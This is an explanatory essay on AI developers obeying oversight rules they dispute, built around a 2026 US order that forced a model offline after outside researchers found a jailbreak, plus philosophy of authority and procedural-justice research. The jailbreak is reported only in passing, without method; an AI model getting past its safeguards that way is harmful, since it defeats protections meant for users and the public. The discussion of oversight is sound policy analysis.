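# Accepting binding AI oversight that developers, staff or governments disagree with

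## Being bound by a rule one disagrees with

Binding oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people who build and release AI systems are subject to checks on their work that they cannot waive. Governments create some of these checks by law or order, and companies set others for themselves and their staff. Foreign inspection of nuclear sites, which some governments accept, is a possible model for checks between states. People often disagree with the checks that bind them, and sometimes follow them anyway. Accepting such a rule means following both its letter and its purpose, even when nobody is watching, while still thinking it mistaken and remaining free to argue for changing it.

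The export controls placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are an example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 on 9 June as a general-use version of Mythos 5. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners and added extra safeguards to Fable. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day trying without success to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about half past five that afternoon, the government sent a letter placing both models under export controls. By about ten o'clock, users had lost access to Fable.

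The US government's order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, but it said the government was wrong. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that Fable's safeguards reduced the risk to about that of models already on the market.

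The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic still held that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Most of the technical evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, and Katie Moussouris, the outside security expert who backed it, had read the Amazon report at the company's invitation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident". Whichever side was right about the danger, Anthropic withdrew a product it considered fit to sell.

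### Checks, and what makes them binding

An oversight procedure is a required check on AI work. It may be an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, or an audit of the developer's safety practice. Some procedures apply at a set moment, such as an incident report after something has gone wrong, or a release gate, which a model must pass before the developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Others allow someone to inspect the work or order it to stop, as the June letter did. Outside evaluators, who do not work for the developer, often carry out the tests and audits. Where they might see trade or state secrets, the two sides can agree on managed access, which limits the inspection to protect the secrets but still lets the inspector answer the question asked.

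Many of these procedures began as company policy. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy that ties levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Publishing a framework is a form of self-binding, because the company limits its own later choices. Legislatures have since added legal duties. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California has required companies to publish frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, a New York act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent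 audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before deployment and create a power to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

Required checks differ in how firmly they bind. On 12 June officials demanded at midday and again at half past five that Fable be taken offline. It stayed online after the first demand and went offline after the second. The findings about the jailbreak had not changed in between, but the letter had turned a request into a binding rule, meaning one that the party it governs cannot lift, reinterpret or ignore on its own without real consequences. How firmly a rule binds depends on who can change it, who judges a breach, what happens after a breach, and whether the rule also covers the party's rivals.

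| Rule | Who can change it | Who judges a breach | What a breach costs | Does it cover rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety framework | The company | The company, unless it hands the question to an outsider | Reputation, and the trust of staff and customers | No, each company writes its own |
| The White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | The signatories | An auditor the company works with, and a committee of its board | Nothing in law | Only the six companies that signed |
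| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | The state legislature | The attorney general and the courts | Civil penalties | Yes, every large developer within its reach |
| A nuclear inspection treaty | The member states together | International inspectors and their governing board | Exposure, and sanctions if other states agree on them | Only states that have joined |

The "super intelligence" accord shows that calling a rule binding does little to make it so. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

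The tests about judging and about cost have a parallel in political theory. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three conditions for accountability from Mark Bovens: an outsider can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that body can impose consequences. The table leaves out the first condition. A judge cannot assess conduct that it cannot see or understand, and Rost argues that this is a growing problem for bodies that oversee the most capable models. A mild penalty that rests on good information may therefore bind more than a penalty that is severe only on paper.

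A rule can bind one company firmly without covering its rivals. Only the government could lift the June order or judge a breach of it, but the order applied to two models from one developer. An administration official told Axios that other models fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Uneven coverage makes obeying harder, because customers can leave for a competitor. It also produces what theorists call an assurance problem, in which each party would follow a rule if sure that the others would too. Drafters sometimes deal with this through an escape clause, which makes it easier to enter a commitment but also to leave it, by releasing a party under stated conditions, such as rivals not being bound.

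### What the disagreement is about

A party that disagrees with a rule may object to at least four things: its goal, the standard it applies, the authority behind it, or a particular decision made under it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June distinguishes these objections. Anthropic accepted the goal, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected strongly to the standard, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, new releases would stop across the industry. It called the order a legal directive and obeyed it, but wanted such decisions to come from a transparent process set out in statute, and said that this one had not. It also thought that the finding that this jailbreak in this model threatened national security was a misunderstanding.

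Each kind of disagreement has its own remedy. A company that disputes a verdict can bring better evidence or appeal. If it dislikes the rule's content, it can ask for an amendment, and if it doubts the overseer's authority, it may go to court or press for a statute. Someone who rejects the rule's goal wants repeal and will probably feel wronged by every verdict. A party will therefore accept a rule most easily if it disputes only one verdict and agrees with the rule's content, authority and goal.

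Legitimacy, which is central to disputes about authority, is the belief of those governed that an authority has the right to decide, whatever they think of its decisions. Rost uses the word differently, calling an arrangement legitimate if its decisions rest on reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept. A company's belief in a regulator's right to decide may not match the quality of the regulator's reasons. The belief, rather than the quality of the reasons, helps predict whether the company will obey.

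Outsiders often misread what a critic of a rule objects to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, granted in June that extensive safety testing was necessary but added that he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On its face, the second remark is a complaint about the rule's content, and perhaps about the government's authority, from someone who shares the goal, though an opponent could quote it as hostility to oversight.

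### From agreement to refusal

The simplest response to a rule is to agree with it, which is easy when the rule requires little. Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Less than two weeks later, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials were claiming that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic's general praise for the order had not settled what it would do when officials asked for something specific.

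Anthropic's conduct after the June letter is the best AI example of acceptance so far, though an imperfect one. The company went further than the order required, shutting out American users whom the order did not mention. It also served the order's purpose by adding a filter to block a behaviour that it considered nearly harmless. But it wanted its models back on sale, and the filter may have been a condition of that. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied and limited the model to vetted partners. Nobody had issued an order, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's model offline, and a person familiar with that episode had told Axios that it amounted to de facto licensing.

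Grudging compliance means obeying only as far as one expects to be checked. For example, a developer might run every required evaluation on the models it sells, because buyers and regulators will ask for the results, but skip them on a stronger model that only its own engineers use. Creative compliance means meeting the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. If a release gate applies to "general release", a developer could open a model to millions of people and call it a preview. It could also test one version, then keep training and ship another. These examples are invented. Well-documented cases are hard to find, partly because such conduct works only while outsiders fail to notice it, so their scarcity is only weak evidence that it seldom happens.

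Open refusal leaves a record. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in January 2026 the department cancelled a $200 million deal, as Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reports. That dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not about an oversight procedure, but the refusal was public and expensive. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused anything in the hours before the June letter. The Decoder states that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily, while a source close to the company told Axios that it had never refused to resolve the issue. Even if The Decoder is right, Anthropic turned down a request and did not defy an order.

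### Why cheap rules prove little

From outside, these responses can look identical. Suppose that following a rule costs a company *c*, that the company itself sees a benefit *b* in the safeguard, that a breach would come to light with probability *p*, and that exposure would cost it *F*. A company that merely calculates will follow the rule whenever

*b* + *pF* ≥ *c*.

When *c* is less than *b* + *pF*, a company's obedience doesn't show that it accepts the rule, because a company with no respect for the rule would also obey. This happens when the rule is easy to follow (*c* is close to zero), when the company agrees with it (*b* is large), or when it is well policed (*pF* is large). Obedience is evidence of acceptance only when *c* exceeds *b* + *pF*, meaning that the rule is burdensome, the company thinks it pointless, and the company could probably get away with a breach.

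Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company accepts rules as binding or follows them only when it calculates that doing so is in its interest. Both kinds of company will file an easy form 99 times in 100, so even a hundred filed forms don't change the observer's estimate. Now suppose a rule causes a three-month delay, the company thinks it useless, and nobody can easily check compliance. If an accepting company would follow the rule eight times in ten and a calculating one once in ten, seeing the company obey once raises the odds that it accepts rules from even to eight to one. But when breaches are hard to see, so is obedience, and outsiders may learn of either only years later, from a leak or a former employee.

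By this standard, the public record on AI is thin. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice. The June withdrawal was expensive and Anthropic thought it unjustified, but anyone with an account could see whether Fable was still running, so it is poor evidence of how the company would behave unobserved. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no specific incident lay behind the decision. The delay is also weak evidence of willingness to defer, because Anthropic itself thought it worthwhile. In the terms of the formula, *b* was high, and the company did not have to defer to anyone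 else's judgment.

### Two hard cases

A company that obeys a rule while lobbying for its repeal still accepts the rule, even if the lobbying is unattractive, because the definition leaves the company free to argue. It obeys the current rule and lobbies over what the legislature should do next. A critic could reply that a rich company that expects to win is only waiting for repeal and that its compliance is shallow. This is a serious objection, and the way to answer it is to look at the company's conduct. If the company hires the testing staff that the rule requires and keeps using them after the repeal bill fails, it has accepted the rule. If it leaves the posts empty because the rule may soon be gone, it is complying grudgingly. Lobbying to cut the inspectors' budget is different, because it weakens the rule now, without a vote to change it.

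The other case is a company that obeys a rule it has just rewritten. Whether the rule was binding depends mainly on who can change it. If the company could rewrite the rule alone and without serious consequences, the rule did not bind it, so the company did not accept any constraint by obeying it. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, which is sensible because nobody knew in 2023 what models would be able to do in 2026. A revision is therefore not a bad sign in itself, and its timing and direction matter more. Loosening a release gate when no model is near it is a policy revision. But if a company loosens the gate after a finished model has failed it, the company has lifted the rule for that model, even if it followed its own amendment procedure.

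A law can close part of this gap. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so the state, and no longer just the company, can judge a breach. But the company still drafts most of the content and can therefore fully comply with the law while promising less each year. Whether that counts as creative compliance depends on what the legislature meant the framework to achieve.

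## Reasons to follow a rule one thinks mistaken

A company guided only by self-interest will stop following a rule once obeying it no longer benefits the company. Legal and political philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone in that situation has another reason to obey. The reasons they propose depend on different features of a rule, such as who made it or who else follows it, so an AI company may have a strong reason to follow one rule it dislikes and almost none to follow another.

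### Letting a rule replace one's own judgment

Most reasons for doing something depend on what the thing is. A developer has reason to test a model for biological risk because the model might help someone make a pathogen. A rule, like a promise, is supposed to supply a reason that holds whatever the rule requires. If a regulator requires that test, the rule gives the developer a reason to run it, and would give the same reason to run a different test if the regulator had chosen that one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons content-independent and developed the idea in an essay on commands that appeared in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997). Noam Gur reports that some legal theorists think the notion captures a key feature of law, while others dispute it.

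Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the underlying difficulty as how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His earlier answer, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), begins with the claim that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. He then adds what he calls the normal justification thesis, which Rocchè (2026) quotes in full in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*. It holds that one person has authority over another if the second would probably follow the reasons that already apply to them better by accepting the first's directives as binding than by working things out alone. From this Raz concludes that the directive should replace the subject's own weighing of those reasons rather than count as one more reason to weigh.

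A small calculation shows why Raz insisted that an authority's directives replace people's own judgment. Suppose that over a hundred releases a regulator would be wrong about ten and a developer about twenty, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 releases, and the regulator will be right about 18 of those. A developer that always defers will therefore make ten mistakes, instead of the twenty it would make by following its own judgment whenever it disagreed. Raz accepted that people must then sometimes follow directives that are wrong. If every mistaken directive were open to challenge, he wrote, "the advantage gained by accepting the authority" would disappear.

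Raz limited the argument to matters on which the authority's judgment is better than the person's own. In his example, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law on drug safety, though she should defer on other subjects. AI developers can claim the same exemption, since they usually know their own models better than a regulator does.

Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that the exemption must extend beyond experts, because people with no special training can spot an authority's mistake when they know something about the case at hand. He imagines a government that restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and someone whose suffering relative is a few streets away, just across a boundary. That person may know no epidemiology and still see that the boundary is a poor guide to what to do for the relative. Laws must be simple for people to coordinate by them,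 so they are known to go wrong in particular cases. A gate that covered every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would likewise catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones just below the line.

Raz allowed disobedience when a mistake is clear without deliberation. Quigley replies that many serious mistakes are only suspicious, somewhere between obvious and hidden, and that those cases are worth thinking through. The example of the hundred releases supports him. Suppose that in five of the 26 disputes the developer has specific evidence that the regulator lacks, and is right in four of the five. If it defers in all but those five, it makes seven mistakes, compared with ten if it always defers.

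Picking the five is difficult. Raz worried that personal bias would distort the choice, so Quigley proposes allowing for bias by disobeying only when confidence is well above 50%, say over 75%, with the threshold depending on the stakes. Quigley also thinks people should mostly obey out of habit, without deliberating, until something makes them stop and think. A developer would then run the gate routinely and scrutinize only verdicts that looked odd.

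One of Quigley's own cases shows that someone can think an official mistake through and act on the conclusion by arguing in public, without disobeying. In March 2020 the academic Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that official US advice against general mask-wearing was misleading. The advice treated masks as useful for medical staff but not for the public, which made little sense unless the real worry was supply. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its position in April, apparently in part because of her criticism. The case does not test obedience, because the advice was not binding.

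### Disagreement as the reason for a common rule

Raz's argument depends on the authority making better decisions than its subjects. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the argument cannot explain why a democratic decision should bind people regardless of how likely it is to be sound. Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) offers a reason to obey that does not require the authority to be wiser. Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith about justice and policy, even after long discussion. On some matters they still need to act together, and would rather have a common rule they think second-best than have everyone act on their own view. Such a rule is useful only if it also binds the people who opposed it, because excusing everyone who disagreed would leave them without a common rule. Thinking a law mistaken is therefore not by itself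 an excuse for breaking it, since laws exist to deal with such disagreement.

Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk a company may impose on the public. Better evidence could show whether a jailbreak exposes serious software flaws, but developers, their customers and people who don't use the tools may still reasonably disagree about what chance of a major cyberattack is worth accepting for better coding tools. The need for a common answer is strongest where one company's release puts everyone at risk, and weaker where the danger falls on customers who chose the product.

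But the need for some common rule does not show that people must follow the one they have. Quigley points out that a tyranny can also coordinate people, by harsh punishment, without any right to their obedience. Waldron answers that a majority vote gives each person's view equal weight, so the losing side still had a share in the decision. Experiments on fair procedure can test whether losers see it that way. As a justification, his argument gives more support to laws passed by an elected legislature than to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came in a letter from officials. And people abroad, who share many of the risks, have no vote on American statutes.

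A company's own safety framework has still less backing. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that private firms can make their decisions less arbitrary by imitating public institutions, as Meta did when it set up a court-like Oversight Board for content moderation. But imitation does not explain why the firm should hold the power. The same objection applies to a developer that overrides a statute because its own analysis found the risk acceptable. Even if the analysis is excellent, nobody authorised the developer to decide on the public's behalf.

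### What a company owes to those who hold back

If five developers hold back new models until outside evaluators have finished and a sixth releases at once, the sixth wins customers while the others wait and benefits from the public confidence their caution has earned. In a 1955 article, Hart held that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls built on this in 1964 with his principle of fair play. As Simmons explains in *The Principle of Fair Play*, Rawls requires that the scheme be just, benefit its members and need nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must also require some sacrifice from each member, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. If these conditions are met, anyone who has accepted the benefits owes the others a share of the restraint.

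This argument can apply even to a badly designed rule. Simmons imagines a community that bans lawn-watering in the evening to protect its water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if only half the members complied. The ban is inefficient, but he thinks a member who waters in the evening still wrongs the others. A developer may similarly be right that exempting its own harmless model would hurt nobody, but it would still be taking an advantage that its rivals had given up.

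The strongest objection is that a person can receive a benefit without accepting it. Simmons describes a mad doctor who kidnaps someone and injects them with a drug that makes them cleverer and stronger. The victim has not accepted this benefit, because accepting one requires wanting it or trying to get it, or at least not trying to avoid it. A developer that fought the gate might say that it never wanted the resulting public confidence, but its conduct may show otherwise, for example if it tells customers that its models have passed the official tests. Rawls later decided that fair play could not explain why citizens in general must obey the law. This doubt is less serious for a company, which chooses to enter a market, than for someone born into a state.

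Simmons also questions the condition that the whole scheme be just, and suggests that participants may owe restraint in proportion to the benefits the scheme allots them. If so, a start-up that gains little from public trust in the most capable models owes less than the market leaders do. California's decision to bind only large developers fits this view well. Participants also owe this duty to each other, and it weakens when the others stop cooperating, even for a participant that could bear the burden of obeying alone. Fair play gave Anthropic little reason to obey the June order, since no rival was restraining itself under it.

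### Judging one's own case

English courts have long refused to let anyone judge a case in which they have a financial stake. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor because he held shares in the canal company that had won, although the judges did not think the shares had influenced him. The argument for such strictness is that a stake can bias people without their noticing, and nobody else can measure how much, so someone without the stake should decide if one is available. John Locke similarly argued that people need governments because self-love makes them partial in their own disputes.

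A developer that decides whether its own finished model is safe to sell has a much larger stake in the decision than the Lord Chancellor had. The staff who sign off may hold shares, have promised a launch date, or expect a rival to release first. Even honest staff can bias the decision by asking for another round of tests after a bad result and stopping after a good one.

Regulators have interests too. An official who lets a dangerous model through may lose their job, while few people will blame one who delays a harmless model, and a politician may favour one company over another. Moving the decision to an agency can therefore replace one bias with another. One argument for doing so anyway is that a court can review an agency's decision more easily than outsiders can review a developer's private one, but this is as much a reason for a right of appeal as for a duty to obey. An outside evaluator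 with nothing to gain from either verdict, if one can be found, might be a better judge than the developer or the agency.

### A gate that is wrong nine times in ten

Imagine a release gate that holds ten models for extra testing. Nine turn out to be harmless. The tenth would have caused a disaster, which the delay gives the developer time to prevent. Each needless delay costs *D*, and the disaster would have cost *H*. The gate pays when

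*H* > 9*D*.

If a delay costs $50 million and nine out of ten verdicts to delay are mistaken, the gate is worth having as long as the disaster it prevents would have cost more than $450 million. If the disaster would have cost $1 billion, the gate is well worth having, even though a developer who calls any particular verdict mistaken will usually be right.

Rocchè calls this kind of strategy indirect because people follow a procedure they know to be imperfect in order to do better in the long run. He suggests, without testing this, that people find such rules tiring because they do not feel how risky their own spontaneous reasoning is. A developer can calculate the cost of nine delays, but nobody can observe a disaster that the rule prevented.

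The costs of delay and disaster also fall on different people. Suppose the developer pays for every delay but would bear only a tenth of the cost of a disaster, through lawsuits and lost customers. For the developer, the gate then costs $450 million and saves $100 million. A purely commercial developer would want to abolish the gate, although the public gains from it.

So far nobody can tell the ten models apart in advance. If the developer could pick out the tenth itself, it would hold that one, release the others and save $450 million, and the gate would be pure waste. Suppose instead that the developer catches the dangerous model with probability *s* and never holds a harmless one. Relying on the developer then costs (1 − *s*)*H* on average, so the gate is still the better choice when

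(1 − *s*)*H* > 9*D*.

If *H* is $1 billion, the gate is better unless the developer would catch the dangerous model more than 55% of the time. If *H* is $10 billion, that threshold rises to 95.5%.

A good record does little to show that *s* is high. A company that could not recognise danger and released everything would also see nine releases in ten go well. Commercial pressure probably also does the most damage when the danger is greatest, because the most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most profitable. The Fable jailbreak is a little direct evidence against a high *s*, since outsiders needed only about two days to find a weakness in a model that Anthropic had judged fit for release, though Anthropic describes the weakness as minor.

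The example also shows how demanding a penalty for bias would have to be. A developer that knows only that nine held models in ten are harmless can be 90% confident that a given hold is a mistake. That exceeds Quigley's illustrative 75% threshold, so the developer would release all ten. Release is the better choice only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). With *D* at $50 million and *H* at $1 billion, the developer would have to be more than 95% sure that the model was harmless, and with *H* at $10 billion, about 99.5% sure. Few forecasts about a new kind of model deserve that much confidence. A developer with such strong evidence can usually show it to the regulator and shorten the delay.

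### The case against deference

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, would reject a duty to obey even the wisest regulator. He argues that people are responsible for what they do, and that taking responsibility means making the final decision themselves. He defines obeying as doing what someone commands because they command it. An autonomous person never does that, so no state has a right to obedience.

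Wolff's rejection of authority still allows people to follow orders. He writes that on a sinking ship he might follow the captain's orders because confusion would be dangerous, and that he would follow a passenger's for the same reason if everyone else were doing so. An engineer could likewise follow both the letter and the purpose of a release gate while denying that the regulator has any right to command. Wolff also grants that it can be reasonable to put oneself in a doctor's hands on health matters. Raz's theory extends this to any authority whose guidance is better than one's own judgment.

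Wolff's stronger point is that people who obey remain responsible for what they do. But Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority* that obeying a binding command transfers responsibility for compliance to the person who gave it. The difference would matter if a developer followed an order to switch off a system and people were harmed as a result. It matters less when a model passes every required test and then does damage, because the regulator permitted the release but did not command it, so the developer is responsible on either view.

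Regulators often know less than developers about what a particular model can do, and on that question Raz's argument may give a developer no reason to defer. But the developer has no such advantage in deciding how much risk the public should bear. It also creates part of the knowledge gap, because it holds the test results and chooses who sees them. If it withholds evidence, it has a weak case for ignoring a decision on the grounds that the regulator was ignorant.

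A rule that itself raises risk is harder to defend. Suppose every change to a model, including a repair to its safeguards, must pass the gate, so users spend weeks on a version with weaker safeguards. If each of the ten holds leaves the public worse protected, at an expected cost of *R*, the gate is worthwhile only when *H* > 9*D* + 10*R*. With *D* at $50 million and *R* at $60 million, the threshold is $1.05 billion, so a gate that averts a $1 billion disaster does more harm than good. Holden Karnofsky, of Anthropic, has made a related case against rigid commitments by companies. In such a case, following the letter of the rule defeats its purpose. The developer should normally ask for an exemption and give the overseer evidence to check, because a company that wants to release early has a strong incentive to conclude that delay is dangerous.

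How far to defer also depends on what the rule requires. Quigley considers a pilot whose commanders send him to drop a nuclear bomb when the war is largely won. Armies have good reasons to expect deference, but Quigley thinks this pilot ought to stop and deliberate. A release gate mostly requires developers to wait, and waiting needlessly usually loses them time and money rather than killing people, as the pilot's mistaken obedience would. Deference is therefore easier to defend for orders to stop than for orders to act, unless people depend on the system that has to stop.

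### Open refusal and quiet evasion

Someone who decides that a rule is too wrong to follow can break it in different ways. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show their respect for law in general by accepting the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal means declining to comply with a fairly direct order or legal requirement, as when a pacifist refuses to serve in the army. The authorities know about the refusal, but the refuser need not be trying to persuade anyone. Rawls uses the term "conscientious evasion" for principled disobedience that is kept secret, such as covert resistance to fugitive slave laws.

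The usual case for civil disobedience fits companies badly. Rawls would limit it to clear and serious injustice, normally after legal appeals have failed, and a needless three-month delay to a release does not meet that standard. Accepting the penalty also shows sincerity only if the penalty is a real burden. A company that earns $300 million by releasing a model early, announces what it has done and pays a $1 million fine has bought an exemption. If it has also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them, and any public response to the company's appeal will come too late to undo the release. A company that openly refuses to give an inspector its customers' private data does less lasting damage, because a court can still rule on the dispute and order it to comply.

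When a company openly refuses to follow a rule, the regulator can see which model skipped the required check, and can warn users, impose the penalty or go to court. Legislators learn that the company objects strongly enough to accept the consequences, and may amend the rule or confirm it. If the regulator does nothing, rivals will conclude that the check is optional.

Evading a rule removes the protection it provides. If a regulator records a model as tested when it was not, it will plan as if the model had been tested, and developers that waited for the tests will lose ground to the one that did not. Creative compliance can have the same effect without breaking any law, and Rawls holds that people have a duty not to exploit the inevitable loopholes in rules for their own advantage. Evasion also helps keep a bad rule in force. If a rule wrongly holds back nine models in ten, its overseers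 need to see those cases before they can narrow it, and a developer that evades the rule withholds that evidence.

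## Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

Whether people obey a decision they disagree with is a separate question from whether they should. Since the 1970s, social psychologists have gathered evidence that people more readily accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authority reached it fairly. They call this idea procedural justice. If it also holds for companies, a regulator that developers see as fair could get them to comply more often with decisions they dispute, without softening the decisions or raising fines.

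The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) divides fair procedure into fair decision-making and fair treatment. Fair decision-making includes voice (the chance to present one's case) and neutrality (deciding on the facts and applying the same standard to everyone). Fair treatment includes respect for people and their rights, and trust in the authority's motives. Giving reasons supports both, because someone who reads why they lost can judge whether the authority listened. Abiri argues that people will see even an accurate decision as arbitrary unless it comes with reasons they can follow.

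Suppose a regulator holds back two companies' models for three months each. The first company gets a two-line email. The second gets a draft of the findings, spends a day arguing with the examiners, persuades them to correct one mistake, and then receives four pages explaining why the hold stands. The theory predicts that the second company will be more willing to comply, even when nobody is checking.

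### Mock trials, timetables and Chicago

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker collected the founding experiments on fair procedure in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, students played a business game and then stood trial for spying on a rival team. Some had an advocate who chose and presented evidence for their side. For others, a single investigator working for the judge presented all the evidence. Students with their own advocate thought the trial was fairer and were more satisfied with the verdict, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker explained the result by distinguishing control over the process, meaning the evidence and arguments, from control over the decision. They thought people would let a judge decide if they could keep control over the process, because a full hearing makes a fair outcome more likely.

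On that account, voice should not matter once the decision is final. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students, who had to draw up class timetables and meet a target set by the experimenter. Some could comment before the target was set, some only afterwards, when they could no longer change it, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect, so people seem to value a hearing partly for its own sake. The stakes were tiny, though, and a company that has lost a quarter's revenue may care less about being heard.

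Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 he and his colleagues asked 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and they interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for their fear of punishment and their moral views. Those who felt that the police or courts had treated them fairly also thought these authorities more legitimate, and fairness mattered more to this judgment than whether the outcome had favoured them. But Tyler relied on what people said about their own lawbreaking, and people inclined to obey the law may also be inclined to think well of the police.

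Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 samples and found that procedure matters most when the outcome is bad, as winners seldom ask how the authority reached its decision. They also report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on the result, while their opinion of the institution depends more on its procedure. A fair hearing may therefore leave a developer just as unhappy with a hold but more willing to respect the regulator's next order, which would be enough for acceptance.

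Elections are a large natural test of how people respond to unwelcome decisions, since they regularly leave millions under a government they voted against. Political scientists call these voters' willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". In 1997 Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared surveys from eleven European democracies and found that people who had backed losing parties were less satisfied with how democracy worked than those who had backed winners. The gap was narrower in countries whose institutions gave losing parties more influence. This fits the idea that people bear defeat better when they still have a say, though the countries differed in many other ways.

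People on the losing side are also influenced by what their leaders say. After the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump kept saying that the vote was stolen, and most Republican voters told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, although judges had rejected dozens of lawsuits challenging the result. Staff and investors who learn of a regulator's decision from their company's chief executive may likewise judge its fairness by what the executive says. Anthropic's statement in June, for example, left its users free to believe that the order was both mistaken and binding.

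### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

By 2015 procedural justice had become a theme of American police reform. According to *Procedural Justice in Policing*, President Obama's task force used the phrase 43 times in its final report. Critics then asked whether anyone had ever shown that fair treatment makes people obey. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep updated their 2017 review and again found no good evidence that policies to increase fair treatment raise compliance with the law. They accept that people who report fair treatment also report more respect for authority, but they doubt that the treatment causes the respect. They think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, through family, community and history, and that a courteous traffic stop is unlikely to change those views much.

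In a Queensland trial, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned sixty police breath-testing operations to use a new script or to proceed as usual. Officers with the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why the tests mattered, invited their views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script rated the police more highly than other drivers did, and more of them said the stop had changed their views on drink-driving. But only about one in eight drivers who received a questionnaire returned it.

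Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland during the winter of 2013–14, with twenty road policing units in matched pairs. Drivers' trust in the police did not rise, and on some measures it fell compared with the units that carried on as usual. Officers later complained to the researchers about poor communication and about how managers had treated them while Scotland's regional forces were merging into one. The results may therefore reflect a badly delivered script more than the effect of fairness, and officers who feel badly treated may find it hard to treat others well. Neither team checked whether drivers later broke fewer laws, so even the Queensland result concerns drivers' opinions more than their obedience.

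Defenders of the theory point to the breadth of evidence for it. University of Chicago Urban Labs quotes a 2005 review by Robert MacCoun, who was impressed that so many different tasks, populations and methods gave similar results. But if the theory's critics are right, many of those studies could share the same weakness. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran a large number of experiments on public decisions and found that whether people got what they wanted was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. Winners also judged the procedure fairer, so some of the apparent effect of fair procedure must be the effect of winning.

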